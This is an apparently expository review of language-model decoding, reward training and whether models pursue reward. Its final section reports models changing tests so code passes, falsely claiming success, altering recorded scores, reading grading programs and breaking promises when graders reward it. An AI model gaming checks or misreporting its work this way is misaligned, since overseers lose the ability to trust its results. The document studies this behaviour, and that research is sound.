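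The distortion is large. Kempton and Burrell generated pairs of 100-token texts with Llama 2-7B and measured the effect of step-by-step rescaling on the ratio between the two texts' probabilities. In half of the pairs, top-k with k = 5 changed the ratio by a factor of at least 5,600. The corresponding factor was 74 for a temperature of 0.91, which required about as much rescaling on average, and 11 for top-p at 0.77.

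In a second experiment, with 15-token texts, they compared ordinary top-k and top-p with versions that rescaled whole texts. At the same entropy, the whole-text versions produced more probable text, and the usual advantage of top-p over top-k disappeared. The researchers conclude that the distortion harms quality, but they measured quality by log-probability. They had already proved that whole-text rescaling gives the best combination of entropy and log-probability, so the experiment can't show that people would prefer the results.

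There is also reason to doubt it at low temperatures. Kempton and Burrell prove that as the temperature approaches zero, ordinary sampling approaches greedy choice, while the undistorted version approaches the most probable text overall. For Stahlberg and Byrne's translation model, switching from greedy choice to the most probable text would have lowered the BLEU score from 29.3 to 2.1.

### The dispute over min-p

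*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2025) proposed min-p sampling, which drops every token whose probability is below a fixed share of the top token's. With a share of 0.1 in the tea example, the cut-off is 0.07, so the program drops "sea", which has a probability of 0.035. If the top token had a probability of only 0.2, the cut-off would be 0.02, so the program keeps more alternatives when no token is very likely. The method was meant to keep text varied and coherent, especially at high temperatures. The paper was the 18th highest-scoring submission to ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference.

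Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the evidence and rejected the claim that min-p was better. The original study had asked people to rate texts for quality and variety, but its paper left out the ratings for plain temperature sampling, a third of the data. Schaeffer and colleagues included them and compared min-p with plain sampling and with top-p on both measures at three temperatures. They used only the settings meant to give more varied text, partly because Nguyen and colleagues had called the other settings experimental. Min-p was significantly better in 5 of the 12 comparisons before they corrected for multiple tests, and afterwards in only 1, for quality against plain sampling at a temperature of 3. In written comments, more raters preferred plain sampling than min-p.

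Nguyen and colleagues responded with a new study that used different settings and complete stories. Min-p again did better under some conditions, but its scores there were lower than it could get with other settings, so a user who wanted the best or most varied stories would have had no reason to choose it.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested nine models, in base and fine-tuned versions, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They tried 31 temperatures from 0 to 3 and gave every decoding rule the same amount of tuning. Min-p did about as well as the others. Nguyen and colleagues objected to the prompt format. When Schaeffer and colleagues reran the tests with another format, min-p did better than the others for 2 of 12 models.

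In a blog post of the same title, Schaeffer (2025) says the project began with a student who had spent three months trying to improve on min-p. The student came to feel that all the rules were about equally good and that he could make any of them win by choosing which results to show. The re-analysis supports this suspicion but doesn't prove it for every task, since GSM8K results are weak evidence about creative writing. Schaeffer and colleagues call for more research before concluding that all the rules are equal. But if a token's probability were a good measure of its quality, the choice of cut-off would probably have mattered more than it did here.

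### Probability and reward in fine-tuned models

Reward training complicates the question, because a text then has one probability under the original model and another under the trained one. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, relate a text's reward to its probability under the original model. They assume that training has reached the reward-tilted distribution. For any single text, taking logarithms of the tilted formula gives

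log-probability under the trained model = log-probability under the original model + reward/β − log Z

In a large sample of texts, the average on the left will be close to minus the trained model's entropy, for the same reason that long runs of the coin average −0.673 per flip. Therefore

average log-probability under the original model + average reward/β ≈ log Z − entropy of the trained model

The right-hand side is a constant, so a sample with a higher average reward must have a lower average log-probability under the original model. The probability that the left-hand side differs from the constant by more than ε is at most V/(Nε²), where N is the number of texts in the sample and V is the variance of their log-probabilities under the trained model. The proof requires the entropy and V to be finite, which Tan and colleagues show is true for transformers.

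For the condolence notes at a β of 1, the constant is −0.323. The average reward is about 1.064 and the average log-probability is about −1.388. In a sample of 1,000 notes, the sum of these two averages will fall within 0.05 of the constant at least 99% of the time.

The theorem describes less of a trade-off between the two quantities than its name suggests. In a large sample, each average normally settles at its own value, so drawing more notes doesn't let anyone choose between them. Getting a different balance requires changing the decoding rule, which can change the constant. Greedy choice, for example, always sends the decent note, which has a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −1.204. The reward goes down and the log-probability goes up, as a trade-off would suggest, but their sum changes to −0.204.

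Tan and colleagues therefore tested the trade-off across decoding rules. They used a version of Llama 2 7B trained with RLHF to be helpful, and generated 2,000 responses with each of 25 combinations of sampling rule and temperature. They resampled these responses to make 50,000 large collections. Across the collections, average reward and average log-probability under the original model correlated at −0.93. Higher temperatures gave less probable text and higher rewards.

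Individual responses to which the original model assigned higher probability tended to have higher rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.38, even though the collections with more probable text had lower average rewards. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. The correlation of −0.93 is weaker evidence than 50,000 data points would suggest, because they all come from the same 25 settings. The rewards also came from the reward model used in training, and people might not have rated high-temperature text as highly.

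A text's probability under the trained model is a better guide to reward than its probability under the original model, because it reflects both the reward and the original probability. Even so, searching harder for probable text can make the output worse. Rafailov and colleagues found that wider beams produced worse summaries.

### Short answers and long reasoning

Whether probability is a good guide depends a lot on how many good answers there are. If someone asks for the capital of France, nearly all the probability goes to one answer, and greedy choice will find it. But millions of good stories share the probability when someone asks for a story, so a repetitive loop or a blank output can be more probable than any one of them. LLaMA's blank outputs fit this pattern, since they were usually absent from the base model's results only on questions with a single answer.

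Fine-tuning can narrow the range of likely responses to an open-ended request, making it more like a factual one. If a model gives each token of a 20-token answer a probability of 0.95, the whole answer has a probability of 0.36, far higher than any plausible probability for a blank one. Kempton and Burrell likewise expect less distortion in models whose next-token predictions are more certain. The drop in blanks from 70.7% to 7.7% in the LLaMA family fits this, although the fine-tuning data always contained full responses, which would discourage blanks anyway.

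The coin example also applies to long reasoning. If each token has a probability of 0.95, a particular 1,000-token chain of reasoning has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻²³, slightly less than that of getting 100 heads in a row with that coin. Even a very confident model will almost never sample its most probable chain. The user needs a probable final answer, and an answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the chains that lead to it. Suppose one chain has a probability of 0.1 and ends in 7, while thirty others have a probability of 0.02 each and end in 8. Searching for the most probable chain gives 7, but sampling gives 8 six times as often. A majority vote over many samples would therefore select 8.

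Choosing likelier tokens often helps on maths problems, as low temperatures did in Ji and colleagues' tests. Mistakes in a calculation are often scattered, like the misspellings, so low temperatures remove many of them. Power sampling, which favours sequences that are probable as a whole, can also help with reasoning. However, the loops Holtzman and colleagues reported came from GPT-2, and all these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so they don't show how badly the reasoning models of 2026 would repeat themselves under greedy choice or beam search, or how narrow their distributions have become.

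These findings weaken the view that the decoding rule supplies a fitness function. Greedy choice and beam search do compare scores, but translations and stories got worse when a program searched more thoroughly for text that scored highly on the same measure. Developers get good text by limiting the search, fixing the length or adding randomness, which would make no sense if the score measured quality.

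The view that the score acts only during training fits the evidence better. Cross-entropy rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its training text, and a model can do this perfectly even if its most probable output is a blank page. The view that trained probabilities encode a reward is also consistent with the evidence, but the reward is in how training changed the probabilities, and a text can be very probable even if training did not raise its probability. The best support for an outside fitness function is the score of 34.8 for the best of 30 random translations, because the models had already generated those translations and lacked only a good way to choose among them.

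The experiments provide much less evidence about whether a network has learned to pursue a score of its own. If it has, that score need not be the probability of its text. A blank page with a probability of 1 in 10,000 may well be the model's most probable output, which is what exact search finds, but when sampled the model will write something else 9,999 times out of 10,000.

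## Whether reward training adds abilities or re-weights existing ones

When a verifier supplies the reward, the formula for reward training multiplies the base probability of every correct answer by the same factor and then rescales. On this account, training only makes some existing answers more common. Lambert similarly describes training as turning behaviours that worked only occasionally in the base model into reliable ones. Researchers have tested the account by giving base and trained models many attempts at the same problems, and by trying to get the same improvement without any training.

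### What the formula predicts

Suppose a base model solves a problem with probability s, and the verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The tilted formula then gives

new chance of success = s · e^(1/β) / ( s · e^(1/β) + 1 − s )

If s is one in a million and β is 0.05, the multiplier e^20 is about 485 million and the new chance of success is 99.8%. Re-weighting can therefore make a model reliably solve a problem it almost never solved before. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that softmax gives every possible text a probability above zero. Strictly speaking, every answer already exists in the base model, so the claim that training only re-weights existing answers would be true whatever the model learned.

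In practice, reward training can strengthen only what the model samples. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem on each attempt, eight attempts on each of 1,000 passes through the data would give it a 0.8% chance of ever solving it, unless practice on other problems made a solution more likely first.

The formula also gives a testable prediction that the trained model should do at least as well as the base model on every problem, whatever the number of attempts, because the new chance of success is never lower than s.

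### Many attempts at the same problem

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. For a single problem it is 1 − (1 − s)^k. Researchers usually draw n samples, count the c correct ones and calculate what share of all possible sets of k samples contains a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − ( ways to choose k of the n − c wrong samples / ways to choose k of all n samples )

If 2 of 10 samples are correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 0.53. Pass@k is the score that best-of-k would get with a perfect verifier, so it measures what a model can reach in k attempts. A user who asks once may get a correct answer much less often.

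A model with a higher pass@1 than another can have a lower pass@k when k is large. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, while a trained model solves one 90% of the time and the other 0.1% of the time. The trained model's average pass@1 is 45%, against 5% for the base model. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model's average pass@256 is 61%.

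Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B and in Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights. Most of the trained models had been trained on mathematics with GRPO, using rewards from a verifier. The trained models did better at small k, but the base models caught up and passed them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, the 32-billion-weight base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. Coding problems and maths problems with images gave similar results.

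They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on those and on 821 others:

| GRPO training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

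Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model sets an upper bound on what the trained model can do. But the second column also contradicts the re-weighting formula, because pass@256 fell even on the problems used for training. The formula doesn't strictly apply to these runs, which had no KL penalty, but adding a small penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. The losses probably occur because the model uses one set of weights for all problems, so an update that strengthens a method that usually works can weaken another that a few problems need.

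Reward training does not always lower pass@256. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, three slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the test problems, and all six exceeded it on MATH500.

The researchers compared which problems each model solved to see where the trained models' solutions came from. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, all but one of which the base model had also solved. For two AIME problems, the researchers also measured how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model. Those answers had about the same perplexity as the more probable of the base model's own answers, which fits the re-weighting account, though two problems is a very small sample.

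By contrast, a distilled model, trained on the written reasoning of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, stayed well above its base model at every k. The training text contained solutions that the model would hardly ever sample for itself.

### Guesses, longer training and harder problems

An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program guessing at random has a 64% chance of getting any given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts, so a high pass@k may partly reflect luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. DAPO-Qwen-32B had fallen behind its base model at large k in Yue and colleagues' tests, but by this measure it stayed ahead at every k up to 1,024.

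This objection is serious for mathematics, but it depends on how reliably the verifier judges reasoning. Yue and colleagues had checked some of the reasoning by hand. Among the GSM8K problems each model solved least often, the base model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing also can't explain the coding results, because a program has to pass every test.

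ProRL's developers at NVIDIA trained a distilled model with 1.5 billion weights for much longer than usual, on logic puzzles and other tasks as well as mathematics. They used a KL penalty and periodically replaced the reference model with the current one. According to *CoScale-RL* (2026), they claim that prolonged training can itself extend what a model can do.

Replacing the reference model between rounds lets the policy drift further, but perfect training still only re-weights existing answers. If two rounds use the same rewards and β, the second multiplies each answer's weight by e^(reward/β) again, which gives the same result as one round with half the β.

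Wu and colleagues, four of whom co-wrote ProRL, tested its models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. On a hard graph-colouring task, an early version answered 96% of the questions correctly at the first attempt, while the model it was trained from answered 12%. With 2,048 attempts, both reached 100%. On a puzzle about counting legs, the early version scored 28% with one attempt and 30% with 1,024, while the starting model rose from 4% to 40%. On three other puzzles, the early version was still ahead at the largest number of attempts plotted.

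Of 3,404 questions, the later version solved 48 that the starting model never solved and failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Some of these changes are due to luck. If both models have a 1 in 8,192 chance of solving a question, and each gets 8,192 attempts, there is a 23% chance that only the first succeeds and the same chance that only the second does. Luck alone would produce roughly equal numbers of gains and losses, so the imbalance is good evidence that training reduced the range of questions this model can solve.

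Choosing the training problems differently may avoid the loss. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) chose problems near the limit of what the model could solve. The trained models had a higher pass@256 than their base models, whereas ordinary training lowered pass@256 slightly on average. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) controlled the pretraining as well, and found that reward training raised pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were difficult but not out of reach. Both results fit the fact that a model learns nothing from a problem when its sampled answers are all right or all wrong.

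A model might also learn to combine skills it already has. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied this in the number puzzle Countdown. After reward training, their models could handle puzzles with more numbers than they had practised with and build expressions with structures not seen in training. Pass@k doesn't show this because it counts solved problems without recording how the model solved them.

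Researchers disagree about how much a model needs to start with. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models with rewards on chains of three to five small algebra problems, where each answer feeds into the next. Models whose earlier fine-tuning had included two-part chains improved a lot. The others didn't improve at all, even though they could solve the individual parts. An earlier study, which the paper acknowledges, found that reward training could teach models to combine skills they had learned separately. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a model with 4 billion weights reached 69% accuracy on three-part problems after reward training on two-part problems, compared with 40% after reward training on single problems. But this comparison doesn't show whether the base model could have solved the same problems with more attempts.

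Results from late 2026 still conflict. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's report on Qwen3-14B, found that training raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. It concludes that training "does not expand" what a model can do. That conclusion is too strong for a test with 64 attempts, because all 64 will usually fail on a problem that the model solves less than once in a few hundred tries.

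### Power sampling

If reward training mostly makes probable answers more probable, a sampler that does so directly should get similar results. Karan and Du built one in *Reasoning with Sampling*, a paper at ICLR 2026. Their method, power sampling, aims to give each whole text the probability

new probability = ( base probability )^α / ( the sum of ( base probability )^α over all texts )

The experiments used an α of 4. The formula is the same as the reward-tilted distribution when the reward is the text's log-probability and β is 1/(α − 1).

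The two-step tree shows how power sampling differs from lowering the temperature to 1/α. With a power of 2, low temperature squares the total probability of each first token, giving 0.6² = 0.36 for A and 0.4² = 0.16 for B, so low-temperature sampling starts with B 31% of the time. Power sampling squares the probability of each complete sequence before adding them up, giving 0.24² + 0.21² + 0.15² = 0.124 for A and 0.36² + 0.04² = 0.131 for B, so it starts with B 51% of the time. Squaring the sequence probabilities reduces A's total more because A's probability is divided among three middling sequences, while most of B's belongs to one.

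A program can compare two texts without calculating the sum over all texts. Karan and Du's sampler therefore works like QAlign, rewriting a draft from a random position, but it uses the base model's probabilities instead of a reward model's score. It accepts a rewrite with probability

min( 1, ( p(new)/p(old) )^α × q(old)/q(new) )

Here p is the base probability, q(new) is the chance of proposing the new text from the old one, and q(old) is the chance of the reverse. In the tree example, with a power of 2 and rewrites sampled at a temperature of 1, the program accepts a change from the best B sequence to the best A sequence with probability (0.24/0.36)² × 0.36/0.24, or 0.67, and always accepts the opposite change.

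The chain of rewrites approaches the power distribution if it runs long enough. Karan and Du build the answer in blocks of 192 tokens and try ten rewrites after adding each block. They estimate that this generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH500.

*Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) replaces the rewrites with a correction to each next token:

weight of a token = ( its probability )^α × ζ

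ζ = the sum of ( probability of a continuation )^α over everything that could follow the token

In the tree, ζ is 0.4² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345 for A and 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 for B. Multiplying these by 0.36 and 0.16 gives 0.124 and 0.131 again, so the correction exactly makes up for what low temperature leaves out.

The program has to estimate ζ for real text. It takes eight likely candidates, samples eight continuations of each, and averages the continuations' probabilities raised to the power α − 1. It then divides one estimate by a sum of others, which slightly biases the result. To reduce the bias, it repeats the calculation with each sample left out in turn. In its slowest case, the chain of rewrites took 2.5 minutes per question, while the new method took 0.22 minutes.

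These are the percentages of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved at the first attempt. HumanEval consists of programming tasks and GPQA of difficult science questions. The GRPO model had trained only on mathematics.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature (0.25) | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling by rewrites | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
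| Token-by-token approximation | 75.8 | 60.4 | 40.9 |
| Majority vote of 16 | 78.9 | 59.1 | 38.4 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

On MATH500, power sampling by rewrites achieved 87% of GRPO's improvement without rewards or training. Low temperature alone achieved 67%, so changing one setting can reproduce much of the apparent effect of reward training on this test. Power sampling also kept more variety. In eight attempts per problem, 83% of the GRPO model's answers were duplicates, compared with 63% for the token-by-token method.

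Karan and Du's largest wins over GRPO are less impressive than they look. With Phi-3.5-mini, power sampling solved 73.2% of the HumanEval tasks, GRPO 13.4% and the base model 21.3%, so GRPO had made the model worse on this test. Where GRPO and power sampling score similarly, they may still favour different answers.

Sharpening and reward training can change a text's probability in opposite directions. Sharpening with a power of 2 would raise the probability of the stock condolence phrase from 0.6 to 0.78, whereas reward training at a β of 1 lowered it to 0.28. Sharpening never changes which of two texts is more probable, because it uses no information about which is better. It therefore helps only where probable answers tend to be right.

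### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested power sampling in a setting where the model's probable answers are less often right. They used Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems. The model solved 10.0% on the first attempt before GRPO training and 19.3% after. On the 2025 problems, power sampling solved 13.8%, about the same as greedy choice at 13.3%, while the trained model solved 22.9%. On the 2024 problems, power sampling did worse than greedy choice.

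Zhang and colleagues found that power sampling recovered only 18 to 27% of the gain from reward training on MATH500, across three pairs of models. One reason this is lower than Karan and Du's 87% is that their baseline was sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which is already sharpened. The sampler itself may also be part of the problem on AIME, where 22.4% of its responses had no final answer, compared with 12.2% for ordinary sampling.

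They then ran both models side by side and sampled from the base model wherever both had the same most probable next token. At the other positions, about 4% of the total, they used the trained model's most probable token.

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35.0 |
| The same opening, with the base model's own top token at each disagreement | 14.7 | 36.7 |
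| The trained model's top token at each disagreement | 18.4 | 43.3 |
| Trained model | 19.3 | 40.0 |

Taking 4% of the tokens from the reward-trained model recovered 90.5% of the gain. A single opening word accounted for about a third, perhaps because it leads to more careful working. The substituted tokens also made the answers nearly twice as long as the base model's, since each one changes the context for all later tokens.

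Three quarters of the borrowed tokens in a sample of successful answers were ordinary changes of wording. The most recognisable was "Wait", which the trained model often wrote before checking its work. The word helps only in the right place. A fixed rule that forced the base model to write "Wait" after certain formulas, whether or not it was useful there, cut the model's pass@1 to 4.5%.

The mixture also avoided the usual loss of range. In a larger run with 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems, the trained model 61.4% and the mixture 67.5%. The mixture's lead over the trained model was statistically significant, while its lead over the base model fell just short of significance. The trained model's preferences can evidently be useful without the narrowing that came with them. Zhang and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove that training created new lines of reasoning.

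### What would settle the question

In the pair of models that Zhang and colleagues studied, reward training left the most probable token unchanged at about 96% of positions, and most of the improvement came from the other 4% or so. The trained model chooses tokens at those positions without a verifier. The failure of the fixed rules shows that these choices depend on context, but it doesn't show what the network computes to make them. The network may have an internal signal that its reasoning has gone wrong, a possibility that Zhang and colleagues raise, or it may have many habits that particular kinds of text trigger.

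Giving the base model more attempts can't by itself show that training added an ability. If a base model fails all 8,192 attempts at a problem, its chance of success is probably below about 0.04%, but it isn't zero. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines expansion as solving a problem that the base model couldn't solve even with unlimited attempts. Softmax gives every text some probability, so training can't meet that definition if the base model samples from its full distribution, unless a limit on length or tool use puts the solution out of its reach.

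A better test would use the formula's other prediction, that training with a verifier that scores answers only 0 or 1 leaves the ratios between the probabilities of correct answers unchanged. Researchers could check this on problems with short solutions, where they can calculate both models' probabilities exactly. The duplicated answers suggest that GRPO would fail this test. A failure would show that training does something other than re-weight by reward, but not that it added a skill, because a model that collapsed onto one familiar solution would also fail.

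To show that reward training adds a new skill, researchers would have to control the pretraining text so that they knew which combinations of skills the model had never seen. The reward-trained model would have to solve those unseen combinations reliably, with valid reasoning, where the base model almost never succeeded. It would also have to beat a copy of the base model fine-tuned only on the base model's own correct answers. If that copy did just as well, selecting from the base model's own answers would be enough to explain the improvement.

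## Whether models act in order to raise their score

A language model told to fix a program so that it passes its tests will sometimes change the tests instead. Cases like this are the most common reason for thinking that models pursue reward, although a model can game a measure without trying to raise the score. Researchers have only recently begun to test what causes this behaviour.

### Four explanations of the same line of code

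Suppose a user asks for a function that sorts names alphabetically and adds that all the tests must pass. One test is wrong and expects "Zoe" before "Adam". The model writes a function that sorts properly, plus a line that returns the wrong order for exactly that test. At least four things could explain the extra line:

- In training, programs with lines like this passed their tests and earned reward, so the updates made such lines a habit.
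- The training text contains many people who cheat on tests, and many stories about AI systems that do, and the model imitates them.
- The prompt asked for all the tests to pass, and the model carried out the task as literally specified.
- The model represents the fact that something will score its answer, and it writes the line because it expects a higher score.

The explanations predict different behaviour when the grader changes, provided that the model learns of the change. If it doesn't, the same weights and the same prompt give the same probabilities, whichever explanation is right. For example, the model might learn that an expert will now read the code and nobody will count the tests. The predictions also differ if the grader still counts tests but the user asks for correct sorting even if a test fails.

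| Explanation | An expert now reads the code, same prompt | The prompt now asks for correct sorting, same grader |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Keeps the extra line | Keeps the extra line |
| Imitation | Does what such a person would do | Does what such a person would do |
| Literal task | Keeps the extra line | Drops it |
| Score | Drops it | Keeps it |

The prediction from imitation is the vaguest, because a cheat who expects an expert reader may well stop cheating. Habits can also depend on the prompt, and one model may have several of these tendencies at once. Still, the table shows why counting gamed tests isn't enough to tell whether a model acts in order to raise its score.

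METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, encountered such counts when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate the model's time horizon. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating.

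| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Its definition of cheating covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids. A literal reading of the task could explain why a model exploits bugs, but not why it uses forbidden strategies. METR adds that the prompt's wording can affect how often a model cheats.

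### Training that leaves little else to learn

In some experiments, the training set-up explains the result without assuming that the model has a motive. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a paper at ICLR 2025, reported that ordinary RLHF made models better at convincing people without making the models' answers more accurate. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the earlier paper's code and found serious problems with it.

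In one of the paper's two tasks, a model reads a story, picks one of two answers to a question about it and argues for its choice. The training program cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without the story. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time.

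Neither network could usually identify the right answer, so the updates could do little except reinforce writing arguments that sounded convincing. A tendency to write such arguments would be enough to produce the reported result.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both networks the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When they restored the missing-text problems but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but it can't fully explain the original result, although Chandna and colleagues claim at one point that it does.

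Chandna and colleagues tested only one setting and did not repeat the study with human judges. The original researchers told them that the limited information was deliberate and realistic for human evaluation. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval can reward models for misleading people, but they dispute that the original experiment shows how much this happens in ordinary RLHF.

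*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) analyses a set-up in which a model writes an answer and a grade between 0 and 1, and the grade becomes its reward. A method such as GRPO would favour answers with above-average grades, regardless of their quality, so training would push the grades up even if the model wasn't seeking reward. The paper did find that grades inflated, but because a model seeking reward would inflate its grades too, the inflation doesn't show whether this model was doing so.

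IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four training games with deliberate loopholes. In one, models had to report whether their own answers were correct. When audits were rare, the models learned to claim success regardless of the truth. In another, they learned to alter the recorded score instead of solving the task. In some of the games, models first found the exploit by chance and the reward then made it common, as one would expect when a habit forms.

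### How far the behaviour spreads

A model that has learned only a narrow habit should exploit measures mainly in situations like those in training. IBM Research reports that the exploits often carried over from one game to another, and that a model trained on a cheating model's output also cheated more.

Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in production training in November 2025. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites it as showing that rewarding a model for behaviour its developers didn't intend can make the model misbehave in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. A habit of special-casing tests wouldn't by itself explain the misbehaviour in unrelated situations.

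*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found a similar effect and a way to reduce it. Misalignment rose only in training runs where the model learned to reward hack. But when the training prompts presented hacking as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, models that hacked scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that didn't. So the spread of misalignment depends on both how often a model hacks and what hacking implies about the character who does it. Hacking implies that the character is a cheat, unless the prompt permits it. This supports an explanation based on some form of imitation.

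The same paper also tried to instil this permission as a belief, by training a model on invented documents that described hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model stated this belief and defended it in debate, but the misalignment still spread. A belief that a model can state and defend may therefore influence its behaviour less than a sentence in the prompt does.

Training against cheating in advance doesn't reliably prevent it either. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, on a written constitution that included the rule "never game an evaluation". They then applied reinforcement learning in coding environments where hacking earned reward. They measured hacking with programming problems whose tests contradict the task, so a model can pass only by hacking. On one set of these problems, reinforcement learning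 raised the original gpt-oss-20b's hacking rate from 3% to 38%. The versions trained on the constitution also learned to hack, even when the researchers kept rewarding them for following it.

On short writing tasks, though, the constitution-trained versions still hacked less than the original model after the same reinforcement learning. In one such task, the model is asked to write a thank-you note and told that the score will count phrases like "grateful". If reinforcement learning had replaced the constitution with a general desire for a high score, the difference should have disappeared here too. The result fits better with habits tied to particular kinds of task, although a weak general desire that the constitution partly suppressed could also produce it.

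### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Some models write about graders in their reasoning without prompting. In a September 2025 study, OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research found that many models reasoned explicitly about how to pass coding tests. Some intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 often searched for the grading program and read it. The study also found that training against scheming generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during that training.

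Højmark and colleagues, from the same two organisations, studied whether a model's beliefs about the grader change what it does. A belief here can simply be information stored in the weights that affects what the model writes. Putting the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model may recognise this as a test. In one transcript, a model chose the users' preference over the grader's because it thought graders would reward that choice.

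They therefore changed the weights, as follows:

1. They picked a choice with no right answer, such as two equivalent ways of building a list in Python.
2. For each belief they wanted to instil, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers. The documents described what an authority prefers and never showed a model acting on it, so the trained model had no behaviour to copy.
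3. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers the first style and users prefer the second. Another copy learned the reverse.
4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each used the first style.

The two authorities have to disagree. A model that learned only about the grader's taste might reasonably infer that users share it, and then a change of style would show nothing about whom the model was trying to please. If R₁ is the rate for the copy whose grader likes the first style and R₂ the rate for the other copy, the measure is

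gap = log( R₁ / (1 − R₁) ) − log( R₂ / (1 − R₂) )

A positive gap means the model favours the grader. Højmark and colleagues tried the method on three models, each trained to please a different party: the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party. The exception was the model trained to please the user, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks, perhaps because the original model already leaned that way.

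They then applied it to four checkpoints (saved copies from different points in training) of a reinforcement learning run for o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on, whether the grader was compared with the user, the leadership or an invented European law. Gaps between two authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little, so the late checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to authorities in general.

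A second test used honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the opposite.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke it if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
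|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

A second honesty test, in which a model can falsify a report, gave the same pattern.

A fixed habit of finishing tasks can't explain the late checkpoint's results, because both copies had the same training before the documents. A literal reading of the task can't explain them either, because both copies got the same prompt. Imitation is harder to rule out. The model's earlier training text presumably included stories about AI systems that do whatever earns reward, and reinforcement learning may have strengthened that character. A model that played the character consistently would pass this test as a real reward-seeker would.

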